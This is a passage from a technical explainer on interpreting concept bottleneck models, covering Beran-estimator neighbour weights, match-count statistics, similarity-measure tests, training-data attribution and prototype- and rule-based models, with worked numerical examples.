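Another option is to report the effect of changing a concept from one value to another. Going from type A to type B changes the risk score by −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, which halves the hazard. Going from A to C adds 0.5, which makes the hazard 1.65 times as high. Any constant cancels in the subtraction, and no average is needed. Medical researchers often report results in this form, as hazard ratios relative to a reference group. This form is less suited to ranking concepts, because the order depends on which change we choose for each one.

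If retraining isn't possible, we can still explain a model trained on logits by using those logits. A concept's term splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_j b_{ij}s_{ij}=k_i\,\bar b_i\,\bar s_i+\sum_j(b_{ij}-\bar b_i)(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of values, $\bar b_i$ is the average of the concept's coefficients, and $\bar s_i$ is the average of its logits for this patient. The first part comes from the overall level of the logits, and the second from the differences between them. For patient 1 they are 1.3 and −1.5. When we raised her logits by 1, the first part doubled to 2.6 and the second stayed at −1.5. A chart could give each part its own bar, after subtracting that part's average over the training cases. A large bar for the first part would then show that something other than the tumour type's probabilities is affecting the prediction. But patients 1 and 2 would still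 get very different bars, even though both tumours are type A with 95% probability.

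## Nearest training cases as evidence for a prediction

SurvCBM also has a version that replaces the Cox model with the Beran estimator, which has no coefficients. The estimator predicts a patient's survival from the training patients with the most similar concept scores. Kirpichenko and colleagues explain these predictions by showing similar training cases and counting the concept values they share with the new case.

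Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace prediction from similar cases to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* from the early 11th century. They see an advantage in the evidence such a method provides, because the neighbours it finds are the training cases that drive the prediction. This holds only for the neighbours the method actually used. SurvCBM selects the neighbours in its explanation by a different rule from the one behind its prediction, so a reader may see cases that did not drive the prediction.

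### The space, the distance and the number of cases

Which training cases count as nearest depends on the choice of space, distance and number of cases. The space is defined by the numbers that describe each case, such as its pixels or its concept scores. The distance is a single number that measures how far apart two cases are in that space.

Suppose a new knee x-ray scores 4 for bone spurs and 2 for joint space narrowing, and there are three training knees to compare it with:

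| Training knee | Bone spurs, narrowing | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 10 |
| B | 4, 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 22 |
| C | 9, 9 | 8.60 | 0.95 | 54 |

Each measure selects a different knee. Euclidean (straight-line) distance selects B. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the scores, so it selects A, which also has twice as much spurring as narrowing. The dot product selects C, mainly because C's scores are large.

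The number of cases can also change the answer. If the nearest knee has a severe grade and the next two have mild ones, the nearest case alone suggests "severe", but a majority vote of all three suggests "mild". A longer list takes more work to read, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the complexity of such an explanation by the number of cases in it.

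Instead of a vote, we can average the outcomes and let closer cases count for more. With $\rho_c$ as the similarity of case $c$ and $y_c$ as its outcome, *Comparables XAI* (2026) gives the weighted average as

$$\bar y=\frac{\sum_c \rho_c\,y_c}{\sum_c\rho_c}$$

Nobody can derive the right space and distance from the data alone. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of either can make prediction impossible, and they suggest looking at the neighbours of wrongly predicted cases for clues to a better one.

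### From pixels to predictions

In pixel space, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a woodpecker against a blue sky will probably be other photographs of small dark shapes against blue skies. These neighbours would be the same for any network, trained or not, so we can't learn anything about the model from them.

Neighbours in feature space, the space of a network's internal activations, depend on what the network learned. But the features have no names, so a reader can see that the network represents two birds similarly without knowing why. In concept space, the reader can also see which concepts the two birds share, provided each score measures the concept it is named after.

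Another option is to look for training cases with similar predictions, but two cases with the same prediction can have quite different concept scores. If a model adds up the scores for bone spurs and narrowing, a knee with scores of 3 and 1 gets the same grade as a knee with 1 and 3, though a doctor might want to treat them differently.

### How the Beran estimator weights training cases

The Beran estimator extends the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which draws one survival curve for a whole group without accounting for differences between patients. At each death, Kaplan-Meier multiplies the curve by the share of patients still in the study who survived that moment. In 1981, Beran proposed basing the curve on the patients who resemble the new patient. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes his two versions, one that uses only the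 $k$ nearest patients and one that gives every patient a weight.

SurvCBM uses weights. Let $s_{ij}$ be the new case's logit for value $j$ of concept $i$, and $s_{ij}^{(k)}$ the same logit for training case $k$. The distance and the weight are

$$d_k=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\big(s_{ij}-s_{ij}^{(k)}\big)^2}{\tau_{ij}}\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_l e^{-d_l}}$$

The second formula is a softmax of the negative distances. Training sets a separate width $\tau_{ij}$ for every concept value, so there are 40 widths for the digit pictures and 17 for the pictures made from CIFAR-10 photographs.

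Here is an example with a single logit, a width of 1 and a new patient whose logit is 0:

| Training case | Logit | Squared distance | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | Dies in year 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | Dies in year 10 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.01 | Dies in year 2 |

With the training cases in order of their times $t_k$, the predicted survival curve is

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_k\le t}\left(1-\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\sum_{l<k}\alpha_l}\right)^{\delta_k}$$

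Here $\delta_k$ is 1 for a death and 0 for a patient who left the study alive. The denominator is the total weight of the patients still in the study. In our example, A and C die in year 2 and together have 0.73 of the weight, so the new patient's predicted chance of surviving past year 2 is 0.27. With equal weights, the formula reduces to Kaplan-Meier, as *SurvBeX* (2023) points out, and the predicted chance would be 0.33.

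A case's outcome may have little effect on the prediction even if the case has a large weight. Suppose A leaves the study alive in year 1 instead of dying in year 2. A's factor in the product is then 1, and its weight passes to B and C in proportion to their own weights. C holds about 5% of what remains, so the predicted survival past year 2 rises to 0.95. A is still the nearest case, with 72% of the weight, but the prediction now depends almost entirely on B.

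The width determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A width of 4 gives weights of 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, and a width of 0.25 gives 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. A small neighbourhood fits the individual patient better, but the estimate varies more because it depends on fewer cases (*KESurv*, 2026).

If the learned width for a concept value is very large, differences in that value's logit hardly affect the weights. Because the distance is a sum over concepts, each concept multiplies a case's weight by its own factor. If a different first digit adds 3 to the distance and a different fourth digit adds 0.1, the first difference cuts the weight to 5% of what it would otherwise be, and the second cuts it to 90%. These factors would explain exactly why one training case counted for more than another, but Kirpichenko and colleagues don't base their explanation on them.

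The distances have the same weakness as the Cox version's risk score, because they depend on logits rather than probabilities. In the previous section, patient 1 had logits of 4, 1 and −2 for the three tumour types. A training patient with logits of 5, 2 and −1 has exactly the same probabilities, but with widths of 1 the squared distance is 3, so she gets 5% of the weight of a perfect match. A training patient with logits of 8, 2 and −4 almost certainly has the same type of tumour, but she gets less than a billionth of the weight of a perfect match. A reader who compares only the tumour types couldn't tell why her weight is so low.

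Similarity can also be measured without squared distances. *Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Survival Analysis* (2019) uses a random survival forest, a large collection of decision trees, and defines the similarity of two patients as the share of trees that put them in the same final group. Predictions based on this similarity were about as accurate as the forest's own. This measure needs no widths, but it is harder to split up by concept.

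Kirpichenko and colleagues found that the Beran version of SurvCBM ordered event times better than the Cox version on two of their three datasets, the digit pictures with a sine in the risk formula and the CIFAR-10 pictures. They add that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures was still quite low.

### The explanation can show the wrong neighbours

Kirpichenko and colleagues explain a prediction by comparing the new case's predicted survival curve with that of every training case and showing the cases with the most similar curves. They describe these as the closest cases "in the concept space", but the distance they define is between curves.

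The three training cases above are enough to show the difference. We can predict each one's survival past year 2 with the same formula, letting each case count itself as a neighbour:

| Training case | Weight in the new patient's prediction | Its own predicted survival past year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The new patient's predicted survival is 0.27, so an explanation with two neighbours would show A and C, even though C carried only 1% of the weight. It would leave out B, which carried 27% and is the only reason the patient's predicted chance of surviving past year 2 is above zero.

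Real training sets have many more cases, and a case very close in concept space will usually have a similar curve. But a case with a similar curve may still be far away in concept space. In the main digit data, the log-hazard is 0.5 times the first digit plus 1.5 times the second, minus the third, and the fourth has almost no effect. A picture starting with 3, 1, 0 therefore has practically the same true survival curve as one starting with 0, 2, 0, although their first two digits differ. A good concept predictor would put them far apart, and the Beran estimator would then give one almost no weight in predicting the other.

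Comparing curves has the advantage of working for any survival model, including those with no weights to inspect. It shows which training cases have similar predicted survival. To show which cases the prediction came from, an explanation of the Beran version should list the training cases with the largest weights.

### How many matches would we expect by chance?

Kirpichenko and colleagues count how many of the neighbours share each of the new case's concept values, and they treat a concept with more matches as more important. In one example, the picture shows the digits 3, 7, 5 and 0. All nine neighbours match the first digit, eight match the second, two match the third and two match the fourth. The researchers conclude that the first digit matters most, the second also matters, and the other two have only a slight effect.

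Some matches would occur even if a digit had no effect at all. If ten values are equally common, each neighbour has a 10% chance of matching, and the chance of at least two matches among nine is

$$1-0.9^9-9\times0.1\times0.9^8\approx0.23$$

Two matches are no evidence that a digit matters, but eight or nine are, since the probability of getting at least eight by chance is less than one in ten million. The count separates the first two digits from the last two in this picture.

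It's a problem when values aren't equally common. If 90% of training cases share a value, we should expect about eight matches out of nine whatever its importance. We can correct for this by subtracting the value's share of the training cases, $q$, from its share of the neighbours, $m$, and dividing by the most that the difference could be:

$$\frac{m-q}{1-q}$$

| Concept value | Share of training cases | Matches out of 9 | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
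|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 3 | 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Second digit is 7 | 10% | 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Third digit is 5 | 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Fourth digit is 0 | 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| A made-up common value | 90% | 8 | 8.1 | −0.11 |

The last row has as many matches as the second digit, but its corrected score is slightly below zero.

Even the corrected scores rank the first digit above the second, although the data were generated with a coefficient of 0.5 for the first digit and 1.5 for the second. The difference between nine matches and eight is a single neighbour, so it's safest to ignore it. In another digit example, both digits matched in seven neighbours, so the match counts again don't show that one coefficient is three times the other.

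As the previous section explained, the notation for these coefficients is unclear, and they make sense only if the researchers multiplied each one by the digit itself. But then the match counts are harder to explain. The digits 3 and 7 give a risk score of 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 7 = 12, and so do 0 and 8, 6 and 6, and 9 and 5. A model that had learned the risks perfectly would predict almost the same curve for all four pairs, so neighbours chosen by their curves would come from all of them. Only about a quarter of the neighbours, or two out of nine, would then match on each digit, the same as for the digits that don't matter. A better model would therefore make this count less useful for identifying the two digits that decide the outcome. The nine and eight matches suggest that the real model's curves differ between the four pairs, or that closeness in concept space played some part in choosing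 the neighbours.

The CIFAR-10 example has another difficulty. The new picture and all its neighbours contain a cat and the same number of flying objects. The neighbours also all have the same number of animals and the same number of vehicles as each other, but the new picture has different numbers of both. Kirpichenko and colleagues conclude that these two counts are unimportant. But if the number of animals didn't affect the predicted curve, we would expect that number to vary among the neighbours. The model may have miscounted the animals in the new picture, in which case the picture's predicted concept values would match the neighbours' even though its true values don't. Comparing the predicted values would show whether this happened.

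The example can't separate the effect of animals from that of vehicles either. The two counts always sum to four, so a neighbour that matches on one must match on the other. Every explanation will therefore show the same number of matches for both, even if only one of them affects survival.

The number of neighbours that share a value also depends on how common that value is. If the researchers drew the photographs evenly from the ten categories, about 34% of them contain a cat. By chance, a picture without a cat would match about six of its nine neighbours, and a picture with one would match about three, so the raw count would make the absence of a cat look twice as important as its presence.

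A better count would add up the Beran weights of the training cases that share a concept value, then correct for how common that value is. This would at least describe the cases the prediction is based on, but it would still raise the score of any concept that tends to occur together with an important one.

### Which features make the neighbours near

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the neighbours is often not enough, even when a classifier predicts by majority vote among them. Each case may have hundreds of features, and the reader can't tell which ones made the cases close. The paper studies two kinds of explanation that name features instead.

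A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the prediction, like the prime implicants in the section on contributions, except that it may contain unnecessary features. Take three yes-or-no concepts and a complete set of training cases, where a case is positive if it has the third concept and at least one of the other two. A new case with none of the concepts is negative. "The third is absent" and "the first and second are both absent" are each sufficient reasons for this prediction. The first reason is shorter, but neither contains an unnecessary feature.

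A counterfactual is the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Barceló and colleagues describe a classifier that uses a single neighbour to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. It recognises a test image as a 4 because the image's nearest neighbour is another 4. Changing 13 of the test image's 784 pixels would make a 9 its nearest neighbour, and these pixels lie where the two digits differ in shape. The counterfactual explains the prediction better than the neighbour alone, which only shows that the two 4s look alike.

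How hard these explanations are to compute depends on the distance measure, the number of neighbours and the type of features. With Euclidean distance and a fixed number of neighbours, the time needed to find the nearest counterfactual grows manageably with the number of features. With the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences, or with yes-or-no features, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for all the distances considered. In practice, the programs tested took less than two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, using one neighbour.

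For a concept bottleneck, a program could often find which concept values are enough to determine the prediction by trying every combination, since ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024. A match count can only give a rough indication of which values are enough.

### Neighbours and concepts in a weather forecast

*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines nearest neighbours with named concepts to explain a network that predicts rainfall in Korea from radar images. The network isn't a CBM. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of 63 concepts, such as "typhoon" and "easterlies rainfall", using labels from forecasters' reports.

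For a given rainfall pattern, their system finds similar past cases by Euclidean distance between the network's internal features. Each image has about 1.65 million features, so the system first uses the probes to find the most likely concepts, then keeps only the features most closely tied to them (300 in the main comparison). Forecasters see the three nearest cases, each with its five most likely concepts and their probabilities. The researchers chose to show three cases after interviewing users.

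Using the smaller set of 300 features instead of all of them cut the search time from 6.8 to 1.5 seconds, and about 47% of the three nearest cases had the right label either way. With 300 features from a standard compression method, 39% did. The smaller set did somewhat worse than the full set on longer lists, with 19% of ten neighbours correct instead of 23%. Even with three neighbours, more than half of the cases a forecaster sees may have the wrong label.

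Displaying the concepts helps a forecaster notice when a neighbour resembles the current weather only superficially. But the probes can be confidently wrong, and they tended to report convection with nearly 100% certainty when a known radar measurement error made rain look heavier than it was. The forecasting network also doesn't use the neighbours or the probes to make its prediction, so both describe its internal features but not how it turned those features into a forecast.

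### Testing whether similarity measures find relevant cases

A model that doesn't predict from neighbours has no neighbour weights, so someone has to choose a measure of similarity. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum tests for such measures.

One test of a similarity measure compares its rankings of training cases for a trained network and for the same network with random parameters. If the rankings barely change, the measure isn't describing what the network learned. Another test checks whether the most similar training case belongs to the class that the model predicted. A third test uses a model trained on two large classes, made by randomly merging the original ones, and checks whether the nearest training case comes from the same original class as the case being explained. For example, the nearest case to a cat should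 be another cat, even if the model only had to tell the two merged classes apart.

They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of data. These are some of the average results:

| Similarity measure | Passed the random-network test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
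| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

A case's gradient shows how the model's error on that case would change with each of the model's parameters. Two cases with similar gradients would change the parameters in similar ways during training. Hanawa and colleagues recommended comparing gradients by their cosine, which did best on both class tests. Dot products did badly because a few training cases with very large values came up as neighbours for many different images, much as knee C did in our first table.

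They also worked out why the cosine of gradients is so good at finding cases of the same class. For a linear layer followed by a softmax, it splits into two parts:

$$\cos(\text{gradients})=\cos(r,r')\times\cos(x,x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs to the layer, and $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the case's label. If a CBM's label predictor is linear and has no constant term, the formula applies to it, with concept scores as the inputs.

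Suppose a model gives a new bird probabilities of 0.8 for woodpecker, 0.15 for finch and 0.05 for sparrow. The predicted label is "woodpecker", so $r$ is (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05). A training woodpecker with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has $r'$ = (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), and its cosine with $r$ is 0.85. If a training photograph were identical to the new one but labeled "finch", its $r'$ would be (0.8, −0.85, 0.05) and the cosine would be −0.96. The measure would put this photograph near the bottom of the list, although a user would most want to see it, because either its label or the prediction must be wrong.

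The measure's near-perfect score for finding the same class comes partly from its use of the training labels. Hanawa and colleagues want neighbours of the same class because users may stop trusting a model if the explanation for "cat" is a picture of a dog. This requirement is reasonable for a convincing explanation, but a dog among the neighbours is sometimes a good reason to doubt the prediction. The merged-class test is stronger evidence for the measure, because the label part alone did no better than chance on that test.

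Later tests, mostly on language models, make the recommendation look less general. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same type of format had a cosine of about 0.4 after correction for noise, compared with about zero for the same benchmark in different types of format. A science question could therefore have a mathematics question as its neighbour just because both answers are a single letter. Nobody seems to have run the same test on concept bottlenecks, but it would be easy to do with bird photographs by varying the species and the background separately.

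In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measures help find particular kinds of training data. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The measures did much worse when the harmless examples included toxic requests that were politely refused, which look like the unsafe examples but have safe answers. No measure was best on every task, and simpler methods sometimes matched or beat those based on gradients.

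A training case can also have a high influence score and still be a poor example to show. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measured how well a mixture of ten selected examples could reproduce the gradient of the case to be explained. A score of 0 decibels is no better than using no examples. The examples that two gradient-based methods ranked as most influential scored about −22 or −23 decibels, while random examples scored −2.6. Examples chosen only for sharing words with the case scored +22.

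The size of that gap may be partly due to the scoring. The weights in the mixture can't be negative and must sum to one, so examples with very large gradients will overshoot a case with a small gradient. This would also explain why the *least* influential examples scored close to zero with the gradient-based methods. In a separate check, the researchers briefly trained the model on the selected examples. Selections that scored above 0 decibels tended to make the original answer more likely, while selections that scored below 0 had no consistent effect.

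In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 measures for ranking training examples, using seven language models and five datasets. The measures use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from another model, or shared words. For random pairs of training examples, they used one measure's scores to predict which example another measure would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for measures of the same kind. Between different kinds it rarely passed 65%, and the exceptions all paired shared words with text embeddings. Two explanations of the same prediction could therefore show a user quite different training cases, depending on which measure the developer chose.

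## Models that predict by matching stored prototypes or rules

The models in this section store a fixed set of examples, patterns or rules, match each new input against it, and compute the prediction from the matches. Deleting a stored item can therefore change the prediction, whereas neighbours looked up after a prediction have no effect on it. The Beran estimator also compares inputs as part of the prediction, but it weights every training case instead of matching against a fixed set.

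The best-known model of this kind is ProtoPNet, from 2019. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, take it as the starting point for a survey of 53 papers. ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of feature lists, one for each region, and compares every region with every stored prototype. It keeps only each prototype's best match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity of a region and a prototype at distance $d$ as

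$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.69. A linear layer then combines the similarities, so a prototype has a contribution just as a named concept does. It also comes with a picture, because training replaces each prototype with the features of the closest patch in the training photographs.

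A prototype picture doesn't come with a named concept, so if it shows a bird's head, the reader has to guess whether the head's colour, shape or texture produced the match.

### Prototypes with concept labels

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, attach named concepts to the prototypes. Their model, PGCM, makes a prediction in four steps:

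1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face, and masks everything else.
2. An encoder turns each part into a vector. The model takes the dot product of this vector with each prototype's vector, and a softmax turns the results into selection probabilities.
3. Each prototype has its own probability for every concept. The part inherits these probabilities, weighted by how strongly it selects each prototype.
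4. The model rounds the inherited probabilities to 0 or 1 and passes them to the label predictor.

With $q_j$ as the selection probability of prototype $j$ and $\pi_{jl}$ as that prototype's probability for concept $l$, the third step is

$$p_l=\sum_j q_j\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here is a made-up example for the hair in one photograph:

| Prototype | Dot product | Selection probability | "Blond hair" | "Wavy hair" |
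|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy blond hair | 4 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Straight blond hair | 2 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Wavy black hair | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| **Inherited by the new part** | | | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Both concepts round to 1. If a user then marks "wavy hair" as absent, the model can rule out the two wavy prototypes, and the part takes all its concepts from the straight blond prototype. One correction can thus fix several concepts. This helped on CUB, where many concepts occur together, but on photographs of faces it worked slightly worse than correcting each concept separately.

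Two training choices tie each prototype to its picture. Halfway through training, the researchers replace every prototype with the closest real image part. The model also recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector contains only information from the picture.

A person can therefore read all the stored prototypes as a table, with a picture and a list of concepts in each row. One row from the face model shows a patch of hair labelled "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The rows that share a concept define it. For example, a part counts as brown hair if it looks enough like one of the prototypes labelled "brown hair".

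If a label is wrong, the person can change that entry or delete the row. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pairs of coloured handwritten digits after relabelling 30% of the 3s as "1" and 30% of the 4s as "8". Deleting the prototypes that ended up with wrong labels raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A 3 labelled "1" is easy to spot among 30 prototypes, but the face model has 120, with labels such as "big nose" that people may dispute.

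Without label errors, PGCM was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM on the digits and somewhat less accurate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs:

| Model | Digits, concepts | Digits, sum | Faces, concepts | Faces, final attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99.2% | – | 84.7% |
| CBM | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| PGCM | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

The evidence that the concepts match their names is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The researchers show example rows in which they find the concepts easy to recognise, but they report no count of how many rows are right and no study with other people. For CUB, they trained the model on features from another network rather than the photographs, so its 350 prototypes are lists of numbers that nobody can check by eye.

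The label predictor in these experiments was a small neural network, so the prototypes explain where the concept scores came from but not how the network combined them.

### One pattern of concepts for each class

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, apply matching to the other half of the model. Their concept predictor is an ordinary network. Their label predictor stores one pattern of zeros and ones per class, which lists the concepts that a member of the class should have. It predicts the class whose pattern is closest to the concept scores, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences:

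$$d_j=\sum_k|s_k-p_{jk}|$$

The scores and the pattern for class A below come from the paper, and class B is made up for comparison:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Pattern of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Difference from A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
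| Pattern of B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Difference from B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Zhang and colleagues chart the differences for the predicted class, and concept 7 would stand out in that chart as the largest source of uncertainty. But concept 7's score is equally far from both patterns, so it doesn't affect the choice between A and B, and A is ahead only because of concept 8.

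They present the patterns as a simpler alternative to the weights of a linear model. In fact, for scores between 0 and 1, the negative distance *is* a linear model:

$$-d_j=-\sum_k p_{jk}+\sum_k(2p_{jk}-1)\,s_k$$

Every weight is 1 if the pattern includes the concept and −1 if it doesn't. For class A, the constant is −4 and the weighted sum is 2.6, which gives −1.4. The section on contributions therefore applies here too. No single concept can have a very large weight, which helps explain why this model kept more of its accuracy than logistic regression when the researchers added errors to the concept scores.

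Conformal prediction uses the same distances to measure uncertainty. The researchers take images they held back from training and measure each one's distance to the pattern of its correct class. They choose a threshold that covers 95% of these distances. For a new image, the model lists every class whose pattern is within the threshold. In our example, a threshold of 1.6 gives only A, 2.1 gives both classes, and 1.2 gives an empty list, which means the image doesn't fit any class well enough.

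If the new images come from the same source as the held-back ones, the list should contain the right class at least 95% of the time. On CUB, the paper reports 94.97%, compared with 92.12% for logistic regression. However, 53.3% of the model's lists were empty, so the 94.97% can only describe the remaining images. This means the model listed the right species for about 44% of all birds, compared with about 65% for logistic regression by the same calculation. The 95% guarantee failed here, and Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on CUB was much lower on test images than on training images.

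On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with five diagnoses, no list was empty and 94.43% contained the right diagnosis. But the lists averaged 3.38 diagnoses, which leaves a doctor with most of the options. When each model predicted a single class, the pattern model was 0.2 to 1.5 points less accurate than logistic regression on the three datasets tested.

### Selecting a rule and applying it to the concepts

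*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes CMR, a model that stores logical rules instead. In each rule, a concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. A rule for "apple" might be "red and not square", with "on a table" irrelevant.

A neural network called the selector gives each rule a probability, and the model applies the rules to the concept scores. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.9 and "square" has a probability of 0.1. Then the rule "red and not square" holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "red and square" holds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the selector gives these rules probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of an apple is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.67.

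Because the rules are fixed after training, people can check them before using the model. In one test, the researchers confirmed that CMR could never predict "wavy hair" for a face it had scored as bald, whichever rule the selector picked, because every usable rule for wavy hair required "not bald". A list of contributions for one prediction can't guarantee this for every photograph. The guarantee covers only the predicted concept, however, and the model may still score a bald person as not bald.

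People can also add rules. When Debot and colleagues gave CMR too few rules to learn every way of adding two digits, it learned some incorrect ones. Partway through training, they added correct rules, such as "3 and 5" for a sum of 8. The model began to use them, and its own rules eventually became correct too.

The weakness is in the selector, which receives the image itself and not just the concept scores. Debot and colleagues prove that three trivial rules are enough for the selector to produce any answer it likes:

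- "Always yes" gives a yes.
- "Yes if every concept is present" gives a no whenever at least one concept is absent.
- "Yes if every concept is absent" gives a no whenever every concept is present.

With these rules, the answer depends only on the selector's choice. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the concepts of the positive examples they apply to. Rules selected for negative examples don't have to resemble those examples' concepts, so the explanation for "not an apple" may be an arbitrary rule that the image doesn't satisfy.

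The results suggest that the selector supplies information that the concepts lack. With a complete set of digit concepts, CMR got 97.25% of the sums right, and a CBM with a neural label predictor got 97.41%. After the researchers removed the concepts for 0 and 1, the CBM dropped to 72.51%, but CMR reached 94.65%. In Colamonaco and colleagues' later comparison on CelebA, CMR predicted the concepts less accurately than a CBM (76.3% against 81.3%) but the final attributes slightly more accurately (84.7% against 84.0%).

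CMR therefore doesn't meet the definition of a CBM. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) calls such an extra route a sidechannel and proposes a training penalty for relying on it. The evidence on how much CMR relies on its sidechannel is mixed. The 2024 paper reports that correcting CMR's concepts helped as much as correcting those of competing models, but Colamonaco and colleagues, three of whom had worked on CMR, found that its predictions responded only weakly to such corrections.

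### Generated pictures as concept examples

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also uses prototypes and named concepts, but only to explain a prediction that an ordinary image classifier has already made. One such classifier tells five species of wild bee apart. An entomologist chose three concepts that separate the species: "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown". Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then generated example images for each concept.

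The classifier's own network extracts features from these pictures, some random images and the photograph to be explained. CoProNN finds the photograph's nearest neighbours among the other images and uses each concept's share of them as its score. If six of ten neighbours come from "fuzzy orange", that concept's score is 0.6. The default threshold for showing a concept to users was 0.4.

Only the features describe the classifier. As with the rainfall network, the neighbours don't show how the classifier got from those features to its answer.

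The appearance of the concept examples depends on the image generator and the prompt. The researchers expected the name *Andrena fulva*, one of the species, to produce just a common honey bee, so they described the species' appearance instead. For snakes, they used the prompt "elongated chequered reptile". A snake photograph may be close to the generated pictures because both show reptiles, even if the classifier does not use the chequered pattern. The "chequered" pictures in the Broden collection show clothing, materials and computer drawings. Chiaburu and colleagues found that such general-purpose pictures described the animals poorly, so changing the examples can change the explanation of the same classifier.

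The main test of CoProNN compared its concept scores with each species' actual traits. *Andrena bicolor*, for instance, is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown. CoProNN's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with that description, while two older methods scored 0.71 and 0.66. This shows that the explanation describes the bee fairly well, but not that the classifier used those traits. If the classifier had recognised the bee by the flower it was sitting on, an explanation listing its fur colour would still score well.

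In a user study, people who saw the explanations identified 8.24 of 10 bees correctly on average, and people who saw only the classifier's answer identified 8.05. The two groups had 34 and 41 participants, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Similar to the model, but not always to a person

Prototype models base their predictions on the comparison they display. But a network learns what counts as similar, and a person comparing the same two pictures may disagree. PGCM's definition of brown hair, for example, depends on how its encoder measures similarity.

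Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this problem in ProtoPNet in 2021. Changes too small for a person to see could make the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. They also trained networks on bird photographs after saving the images of half the species as low-quality JPEGs, a difference that could arise by accident if photographs come from different sources. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two images look almost the same. The network was partly matching the compression, but the explanation showed only a patch of bird. Extra training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

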